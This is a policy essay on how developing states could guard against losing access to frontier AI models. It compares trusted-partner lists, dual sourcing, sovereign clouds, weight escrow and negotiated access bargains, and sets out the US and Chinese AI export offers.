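The United States made a stronger kind of commitment with GPS. In 2007, seven years after it stopped degrading the civilian signal, it promised to build its future satellites without the equipment to do so. A later president could not reverse that simply by signing an order, because the satellites would already be in orbit. Europe was already building Galileo, its own navigation system, and continued despite the promise.

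### Trusted partners

After the June order, G7 leaders discussed a less formal arrangement that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. The National reported that the partners could be countries or companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said sharing the models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, was less keen, telling Euronews (2026) that the G7 "should not lock allies into competing AI dependencies".

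The idea made little progress. The European Union joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, published in October by the Washington think tank CEPA, Reiners (2026) reports that the EU's most senior digital official asked above all for a guarantee of future access to chips and models, but got none. Reiners also says that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 talks. In November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported further disagreement over the alliance.

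Reiners wants Washington to guarantee Europeans access to American AI. He thinks the fear of a kill switch is overblown, because the June order was a knee-jerk response to a reported jailbreak and the government had no other tool. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could find less self-destructive ways than shutting off the country's most profitable companies.

If he is right, a guarantee would require the United States to give up only a threat it had no plans to use. But a promise not to coerce allies would not have prevented the June order, which was not meant to coerce anyone. The guarantee would also have to cover security scares, when Washington most wants to be free to act. Reiners himself thinks American officials want loyal customers while reserving the right to use their dominance when it suits them.

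The European Union's failure is discouraging for poorer states. The EU is home to ASML, whose machines the world's most advanced chipmakers need, and it still got nothing on access. A developing state might do better by going through a company, such as a bank or telephone operator, that Washington had already vetted. The US government could still take either kind of partner off the list.

Trusted status might also oblige a state to give up Chinese suppliers, which would be a large concession for a place on a list. The only convincing test would be whether the partners kept their access the next time Washington restricted a model for security reasons.

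### Suppliers from rival states

A state can avoid relying on any one government's word by using both an American and a Chinese service. In the earlier example of two independent suppliers, the yearly chance of losing both was 0.25 per cent. If the Chinese service also stops in one of every five years in which the American one does, that chance rises to 1 per cent, which is still much lower than the 5 per cent risk of relying on one service.

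Tarapur kept running because India could turn to other suppliers for uranium. But the suppliers gradually adopted common rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that the United States had created in response to India's nuclear test. In 1992 the group required full safeguards from customers. Russia stopped supplying Tarapur in December 2004 at the group's insistence, and agreed to resume in 2006 only by invoking a safety exception.

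Something similar could happen in AI. Belfield proposes an agreement under which states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import advanced chips. If the United States and China both joined, a country that lost its certificate would lose both chip suppliers at once. An agreement on models could have the same effect. International rules that make AI safer could therefore make a second supplier less useful as protection.

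While Washington and Beijing remain rivals, a second supplier is one of the cheapest safeguards. The state has to adapt and test its applications for both services, which adds roughly $140,000 in the earlier example. It might send 5 per cent of its ordinary requests to the second service every day and switch over completely for one day each quarter. If Washington objects to the Chinese contract, the diplomatic damage may outweigh the expense.

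### Running a closed model inside the country

American cloud companies sell several "sovereign" products meant to make a cut-off slower or harder. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) divides them into three types and classes Amazon's European cloud as partner-operated, although Amazon owns it. The last column of the table is inferred from who runs each product, because no publicly known cut-off order has tested them.

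| Type | Example | Who runs it | If Washington ordered the American company to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own cloud with extra controls | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Service could end at once |
| Separate cloud that the provider still owns | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's German subsidiaries, with staff who live in the EU | The parent would have to tell its subsidiaries to stop, and European law might pull the other way |
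| Partner-operated cloud | S3NS (on Google's technology) and Bleu (on Microsoft's) | French companies | Service could continue for a while without updates or support |
| Disconnected cloud | Google Distributed Cloud | Local staff with security clearance | Service could continue until parts or licences ran out |

French companies built S3NS and Bleu mainly to keep data out of reach of American courts, though a local operator also helps protect against a cut-off. Disconnected clouds offer the most protection, but Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of them are. DNeX, a local company, already runs a disconnected cloud in Malaysia.

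A sovereign cloud also needs a model, and OpenAI for Countries helps governments host OpenAI's models in local data centres. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 of its partnerships by June 2026. OpenAI adapts its models to local needs but does not let partners inspect or change the underlying system. It also shelved a large data-centre project in Britain without any government telling it to, so partners depend on OpenAI's business plans as well as on the US government.

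If the vendor controls the model with a key, the renewal schedule determines how long the state keeps access after the vendor decides to cut it off. Suppose each key lasts a year and the vendor replaces it on the day it expires. If the vendor decided at a random moment to stop renewing, the state would have six months of access left on average, but it might have only one day. If the vendor instead issued a new one-year key every month, the state would always have at least eleven months left. The two contracts might look almost identical to a minister. With monthly renewal, the vendor would lose the power to stop serious misuse quickly, so it would probably want inspections in return.

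A state can test these claims before it pays. Its engineers could disconnect the system from the internet for a month and see what fails, then set the clock forward on a spare copy to find out when the licence expires. The hardware would cost about as much as for an open model of the same size, and the state would also pay the vendor's fee.

### Giving the weights to a national operator

A developer could also license a closed model's weights to a company in the recipient state, without requiring a renewable key to keep the model running. The licence might limit who could use the model and forbid the company to share the weights. If the developer or its government later withdrew the licence, the company would breach its terms by continuing to use the model, but the model would still work.

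The operator could then be the weak point. A telephone company with American investors and dollar loans might switch the model off to protect the rest of its business, much as companies over-comply with sanctions. A public body with little American business would be harder to pressure. The state could reduce the risk further by legally requiring the operator to keep essential services running.

The developer would worry mainly about theft. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of security for model weights, and reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Security may have improved in the two years since, but a developer that has struggled to protect its weights in California will hesitate to send copies to operators in thirty countries, because one leak would release the model permanently.

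The provider might agree to hand over an old model, but that would be worth very little. Open models are three to eight months behind closed ones, so a closed model handed over a year after its release would usually be weaker than one the recipient state could download for free. The arrangement is only worthwhile while the closed model is still ahead of open models, which is also when it is most valuable to its owner and most worrying to the owner's government.

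Both sides could run a trial with a less sensitive model. The operator would run it offline for a month while specialists hired by the developer tried to steal the model file.

### Putting the weights in escrow

An escrow agent holds something valuable for two parties and hands it over when agreed conditions are met. Businesses have long used escrow for software, so that a customer can get the source code if the vendor goes bankrupt. A developer could similarly deposit its weights with an agent that would release them to a recipient state if API access stopped. Until then, the state would use the better model and the developer would keep its weights secret.

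A single institution holding the weights would be an obvious target for pressure and theft. The developer could instead encrypt the file and split the key among, say, five trustees in different countries, using a standard method that lets any group of a chosen size rebuild the key. Choosing that size involves a trade-off.

| Trustees needed to rebuild the key | How many could leak the weights together | How many could block a release by refusing |
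|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

A developer that feared a leak would want a release to require the agreement of four of the five trustees. A recipient would prefer two, because Washington would then have to win over four trustees to stop a release. Three seems a natural compromise, provided that no government could easily influence three of the trustees.

The United States could still break the arrangement earlier by forbidding the developer to deposit new models. The stored weights would then become outdated, and within a year the recipient state would do better with an open model. A treaty could treat a missed deposit as a cut-off of access, so that the trustees would release the latest model they held.

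The trustees would also need to check the deposit, because a developer could hand over a weaker model than the one it sells. They could run the stored copy in a sealed data centre, put the same few thousand questions to it and to the public API, and compare the scores. Once a year, they could use a harmless file to practise releasing the model, from the first complaint to a working model in the recipient's data centre.

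Storage would be cheap, and one deposit could serve many states, but guarding it against the best-equipped intelligence services would be expensive. Each state would also need its own servers. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, so the trustees would have to tell states how much memory to buy.

The hardest question is when to release the weights. If the trustees copied the fuel bank's rules, a state under investigation would get nothing, and a state in a serious dispute with a great power may well be under investigation. If any interruption of access triggered release, Washington could not suspend a model over a security fear without sending its weights abroad. In June 2026 officials wanted to keep two models away from foreign military intelligence, but under that rule, suspending access would have made the models easier to obtain.

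No American government is likely to accept escrow without an exception for security emergencies, and that exception would cover the only case in which a supplier state has forced a frontier model out of service. Instead of releasing the weights, the trustees could keep serving the model from their own data centre with its hacking abilities blocked. The weights would stay secret and the clinics would still get their summaries. But the recipient would again be sending requests to someone else's computers, and the trustees would need chips that the United States could refuse to sell them.

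## What would developing states accept in a negotiated bargain?

Most guarantees that would reassure a recipient state also make it harder for the supplier to punish that state for cheating. Suppose the United States offers Ghana access to a frontier model in return for inspections of Ghana's data centres. Washington will want to end access if Ghana turns the inspectors away. Ghana will worry that Washington might end it for an unrelated reason.

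No government has concluded a bargain of this kind, so any account of what states would accept is inference from related evidence. The United States and China are both courting developing countries with AI, several dozen of those countries have signed some form of agreement, and states have long depended on other services that a foreign government can withdraw.

### Either side can break its promise

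Once a state has the weights, inspections only burden it. It may still keep its word because it values its reputation or hopes for another model, but the supplier cannot take the weights back if the state reneges. API access gives the recipient a continuing reason to comply, but it also lets the supplier break its own promise by cutting off a state that has complied or demanding more than the two sides agreed to.

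Economists call this a commitment problem. A deal would benefit both sides, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and the other knows this in advance. The choice between an API and open weights only determines which side has to trust the other, so it does not solve the problem.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran ran into the same difficulty. Iran shipped out about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the agreement's limits. The United States, objecting mainly to the agreement's terms, withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran still had its knowledge and many of its centrifuges, and in 2019 it resumed enriching uranium beyond the limits.

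The break-even example shows how closely the two sides' fears are linked. The stronger model is worth 100 a year to the state, the free fallback is worth 80, and moving to the fallback costs 150 once. Suppose the state's obligations under the bargain, such as inspections, cost it 10 a year. If the supplier cuts it off, the state loses 20 a year in value but saves the 10 in obligations, a net loss of 10 a year. At a 5 per cent discount rate, that is 200 in today's terms, and the switching cost brings the total loss to 350.

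The prospect of losing 350 deters the state from cheating. A supplier that can deter cheating this way could also extract up to 350 from an honest state by threatening to cut it off.

It may not need nearly so much of either. If inspectors caught a state two years after it secretly stopped complying, it would have saved only about 20. Even if the state had cut its switching loss to 15 by practising the move to its fallback, it would still lose 215 by being caught. Recipient states can therefore prepare for a cut-off without making their promises worthless, and suppliers have little reason to object to backup models. But losing an API might not deter a state that hopes to gain something much larger by cheating, such as a military advantage.

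A supplier that cuts off honest customers also weakens its threat to cut off cheaters. Anthropic's foreign customers, for example, had broken no promise when they lost access to two models in June 2026. If the state expects a 5 per cent chance each year of losing access whatever it does, it has less to lose by cheating, and the penalty falls from 350 to 175.

### A free model sets the minimum offer

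A state that refuses to sign can still download Kimi K3. That is its outside option, the best result it can get without a deal, and any offer has to beat it. In the example, the stronger model is worth 20 a year more than the free one, and the expected loss from cut-offs is 7.5 a year. The state should therefore accept obligations that cost it up to 12.5 a year.

That figure depends heavily on the task, since a better model helps little with summarising clinic records and a great deal with defending a power grid. Frontier access is therefore a good reward for only a small part of a government, which fits Modi's request at the G7 for models to protect banks and power grids.

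The outside option is popular. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a newspaper's figure of nearly one billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models. But it might not last, even if no government restricts it. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that nobody can charge a lasting premium for weights anyone can use. She doubts Chinese companies will earn enough from them to keep competing.

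If Beijing used its draft controls to stop new releases, the yearly gap on demanding work would grow from 20 to 80 within a year, as in the earlier example. The same state would then accept obligations costing up to 72.5 a year, nearly six times as much as before. If Washington instead made American clouds drop Chinese models, the outside option would get worse mainly for states that rent computing power.

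The United States and China could take away developing countries' outside option of using open weights only by acting together, because if one stopped releasing them, countries could still download the other's. If the two agreed, for safety reasons, to limit the release of powerful open weights, developing countries would lose much of their bargaining power without having taken part in the negotiation. They would do better to ask for something in return before such an agreement is made.

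### What Washington offers

The main American offer is the American AI Exports Program, which an executive order set up in 2025. Officials now call it the American SI Exports programme, for "Super Intelligence". Companies form consortia, each selling a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. The American AI Exports Program describes these packages as a "menu" that US officials will offer to foreign buyers. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia, which will get priority in export reviews, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

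The terms of the US export programme do little for a buyer who fears a cut-off. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists benefits that a selected package may receive, including introductions to foreign governments, faster licence reviews and referrals for finance. These benefits help the seller, and none of them is a promise that the service will continue. Under the call, selection guarantees neither an export licence nor financing, so a ministry could choose a selected package and still have to wait for its chips.

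The programme requires a closed model to have a majority-American owner, but an open-weight model can come from elsewhere if an American-controlled company installs and supports it and its developer is not from China or another "country of concern". A consortium could therefore sell a ministry a French open model on machines the ministry owns, and the ministry would keep the weights. The government can also make an exception to let a buyer's own "national champion" supply the hardware or the model in its home country. That would interest a state like Brazil, which wants to build models in Portuguese.

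The other American offer is membership of Pax Silica, the non-binding alliance on AI supply chains that gives members access to shared AI investment opportunities. In August, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) described a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI. Under the draft, a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but a US official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". Reuters could not find out when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

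A state that agreed to the draft letter would weaken its own outside option by giving up Chinese training, finance and technical help. It would depend more on American suppliers, who could then ask for more, and it would get no guaranteed access in exchange. But the draft covers membership of organisations, not downloads, so a Pax Silica member could presumably go on using Qwen.

Governments and commentators outside Washington have been wary of choosing a bloc. Southeast Asian leaders have long insisted that they will not pick sides, and NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) quotes the political scientist Dylan Loh as saying that the major powers now apply such pressure much more publicly. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that his country wants "strategic autonomy" and would pursue it by working with trusted partners. Ian Bremmer,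 who runs a political risk consultancy, supports Pax Silica but asks in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances* (2026) whether governments should bet on Trump's policies if they "might not have staying power".

A state that refuses to sign still faces American conditions. In its November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries that now need licences, had joined China's new AI organisation in July. The overlap may mean very little, because the bureau cites the risk of diversion and the list also includes Singapore, which signed the Pax Silica declaration.

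Qatar has the firmest terms so far. Under a deal of 23 November, the United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company may receive 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The buyers must control physical and remote access and check their customers, and American officials will monitor compliance.

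The deal resembles an access bargain, since Qatar accepts inspection in return for chips. But Qatar had also promised the United States an economic partnership worth $1.2 trillion, a promise Ghana cannot make. The deal covers only hardware, and the announcement mentions neither model weights nor guaranteed API access.

### What Beijing offers

China makes its offer through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It had 38 signatories a month later, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Its functions include harmonising technical standards and "supporting an open-source ecosystem", according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

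China also plans about 5,000 training places through regional bodies such as the African Union and ASEAN, Chatham House reports. If 100 countries shared them equally, each would get 50, more than three times the 15 engineers in the earlier sketch of a national service. The places would help with the skills shortage if they are for technical courses, but much less if they are for week-long seminars for officials.

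Outsiders seem to know little about the organisation's funding or work. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak think tank, calls it mostly a "container" for projects that China already ran with individual countries. She thinks it attracts members because it might bring them AI capabilities and because Washington's sudden policy changes make China look steadier.

WAICO members have not publicly taken on any demanding obligations, so joining is easy and membership is little evidence of what they would accept in a real bargain. They also have no public promise that Chinese companies will keep releasing weights. Beijing has offered members extra help with exports under its draft controls, but Chinese officials would still decide on each licence, so a state that joined to escape American discretion would be subject to China's.

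Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both camps by August. Both want it because it has minerals that chipmakers need. If an AI supplier breaks a promise, Kazakhstan can threaten to sell those minerals elsewhere, while most small states have no way to punish the supplier.

### Three possible packages

Research on AI benefit-sharing deals mostly with who should benefit, and much less with whether the benefits could be revoked. Belfield is an exception. He proposes an allied project to build a frontier model and describes two ways to share it with members. Their users could send requests to a central API, or a licensed company in each country could receive the weights and run its own service. He mentions developing countries outside the alliance only in a footnote comparing AI benefit-sharing with the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries provide genetic resources from their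 plants and animals in return for a share of the benefits.

The comparison is useful because it treats developing states as sellers. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* adds that a frontier state, on the other side of the bargain, may share benefits partly to enlarge its market. A state with that motive would prefer to offer API access in return.

Some evidence suggests that payment in credits deepens dependence. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) compares public programmes that help scientists use AI. Where programmes gave out credits, researchers used fewer open-weight models, and the share of papers using AI at all was not detectably different. Where programmes provided infrastructure, researchers more often built on AI models and more often chose open ones. These are correlations, and scientists who already wanted to run open models may have chosen the infrastructure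 programmes. The study recommends open weights and regional computing centres, on the grounds that subsidised APIs widen access but users lose control.

Open weights cannot be revoked, but recipients may lack the means to use them. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a report for the United Nations University, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) stress that people without data, computers and skills may be unable to use a model even if its licence is open. They recommend public computing power for running models as well as for training them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is more optimistic and counts the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories among the main benefits of open weights, but that spread will be slow if states receive the weights without the computers to run them.

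The obvious compromise is to give a state an older model to keep, along with access to the newest one as long as the state honours the agreement. If the supplier ended that access, the state could still run basic services on the older model. The next table compares this package with the two simpler ones for different kinds of state, and every entry is an inference.

| | API access alone | Weights alone | Older weights to keep, plus conditional access to the newest model |
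|---|---|---|---|
| Large state with engineers and data centres, such as Brazil | Would buy it, but would concede little for it | Can already download good ones, so would concede almost nothing | Probably acceptable if chip licences come with it |
| Small state with little computing power, such as Togo | Probably acceptable, especially if cheap | Of little use without servers and staff | Best, if the supplier also pays for servers and training |
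| State under sanctions, such as Iran | Worth very little from an American company | Best of the three | Would keep the weights and expect to lose the rest |

The compromise currently offers less than it seems to, because any state can assemble it without a treaty. Brazil can pay for an American API and download a Chinese or American open model as a backup. An older closed model would add nothing if the free one were better. The supplier therefore has to offer something a download lacks, which for Brazil could be an exemption from the chip licences it has needed since November.

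A large state would also be hard to hold to an agreement. Its engineers can move to another model quickly, so a cut-off would harm it less and be a weaker deterrent. Yet large states' promises matter most for safety, because these states are the most likely to build dangerous systems of their own. They can expect large concessions in return for signing and would probably insist on keeping their national projects.

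Togo's position is almost the reverse. It would give up nothing by promising never to train a frontier model, since it has no prospect of training one. But a supplier would also gain little from the promise, so a deal with Togo would be closer to development aid than to a trade. Togo joined WAICO on 31 July, along with Brunei, Vietnam, Iran and Sudan, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

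Aid of this kind need not be expensive. The national service sketched earlier would need 15 servers with a total of 120 chips to serve 100,000 users. Providing one to each of fifty small states would take 6,000 chips, or 2 per cent of the number in the Qatar deal, and the servers would cost about $260 million. The states would still have to find staff and pay for electricity. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in July that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Such a fund could buy the servers without making each country dependent on one supplier's generosity.

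An American API cannot serve as a reward for a state under sanctions. If the yearly risk of a cut-off were 50 per cent, the expected loss in the example would be 75, against a gain of 20. Such a state will take any weights it can get, and the supplier will have no leverage over it afterwards. An agreement that needs Iran's cooperation would have to offer something other than AI, such as sanctions relief, which Iran has also had reason to doubt since 2018.

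States that merely fear sanctions are harder to judge. At a 10 per cent risk, the expected loss is 15, so the better model is still slightly ahead. But such a state should accept obligations costing no more than 5 a year, which would hardly cover serious inspections. It would gain more than other states from having an older model it could keep and practising the switch to it, because cutting the switching loss from 150 to 50 would raise that limit from 5 to 15.

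The compromise would become much more valuable if open releases stopped. Suppose the supplier promised to hand over each closed model a year after its release. For the most demanding work, the example assumes a loss of 5 for every month a model lags, so a year-old model would still be worth 40 a year. A downloaded model that was four months behind when releases stopped would be worth nothing for that work sixteen months later.

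Suppliers would be most reluctant to share weights once open releases had stopped. Governments that had stopped them because the models were too dangerous to publish would be unlikely to send similar weights to fifty countries. They might provide a model that is good at administrative work but bad at hacking. That would suit a health ministry well enough, but engineers would have to show that nobody could easily train hacking skills back in.

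### Don't states already accept services that others can withdraw?

Nearly every smartphone relies partly on GPS, which the American military runs. The dollar is on one side of almost nine in ten currency trades, and airlines in most countries fly Boeing or Airbus planes that need the makers' parts. If states can accept these dependencies, an API that Washington could switch off may not seem very alarming.

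This is right about everyday use. Governments buy revocable services, including AI, when those services are much better than the alternatives. But the three examples differ a good deal in what the supplier can do and how fast it can act.

Cutting off API access harms the supplier less than degrading GPS would, so it is easier to threaten. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone, and a receiver needs no account. The United States could degrade the signal over a region, but it would also disrupt airliners and its own citizens there. An API provider can refuse one ministry while still serving the office next door.

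Payments are a closer match because banks identify their customers. The United States froze about $7 billion of Afghanistan's reserves in 2021 after the Taliban took power, and Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's in 2022. Russia had partly prepared by building a national card payment system after some of its banks lost card services in 2014. When Visa and Mastercard left in 2022, Russians could still use their cards at home. The risk of losing access has led some states to build domestic backups, but few have stopped using the dollar.

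Aircraft are the most instructive case because the buyer holds the machine but depends on the maker for parts and upgrades. Iran bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution. Washington then stopped supplying parts, but Iran kept some of the planes flying for more than forty years. If the planes had needed a daily code from the manufacturer, withholding it would have made the whole fleet useless at once. States that buy aircraft have accepted something close to the compromise package, in which they keep the product but can lose support, so these purchases are a weak precedent for relying on an API alone.

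The arrangements also differ in what states give up. No state had to agree not to build satellites in order to use GPS. States do accept obligations in return for dollar payments, which is the objection's best point. Their banks screen customers and enforce American sanctions to keep their accounts in New York. But a bank that loses its account can stop enforcing the sanctions the next day, so its obligations are about as easy to withdraw as its access.

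An AI bargain could copy that arrangement. Ghana could admit inspectors every quarter on the condition that inspections stop if its access does. This would make the supplier less safe, because it could no longer monitor Ghana's data centres during a dispute, just as inspectors lost much of their ability to monitor Iran's nuclear programme after the 2015 agreement broke down. But Ghana would risk little by signing. A state that had to close a national laboratory would risk more, because it could not easily reopen the laboratory once its engineers had left. That state could reasonably ask for weights and servers it could keep.
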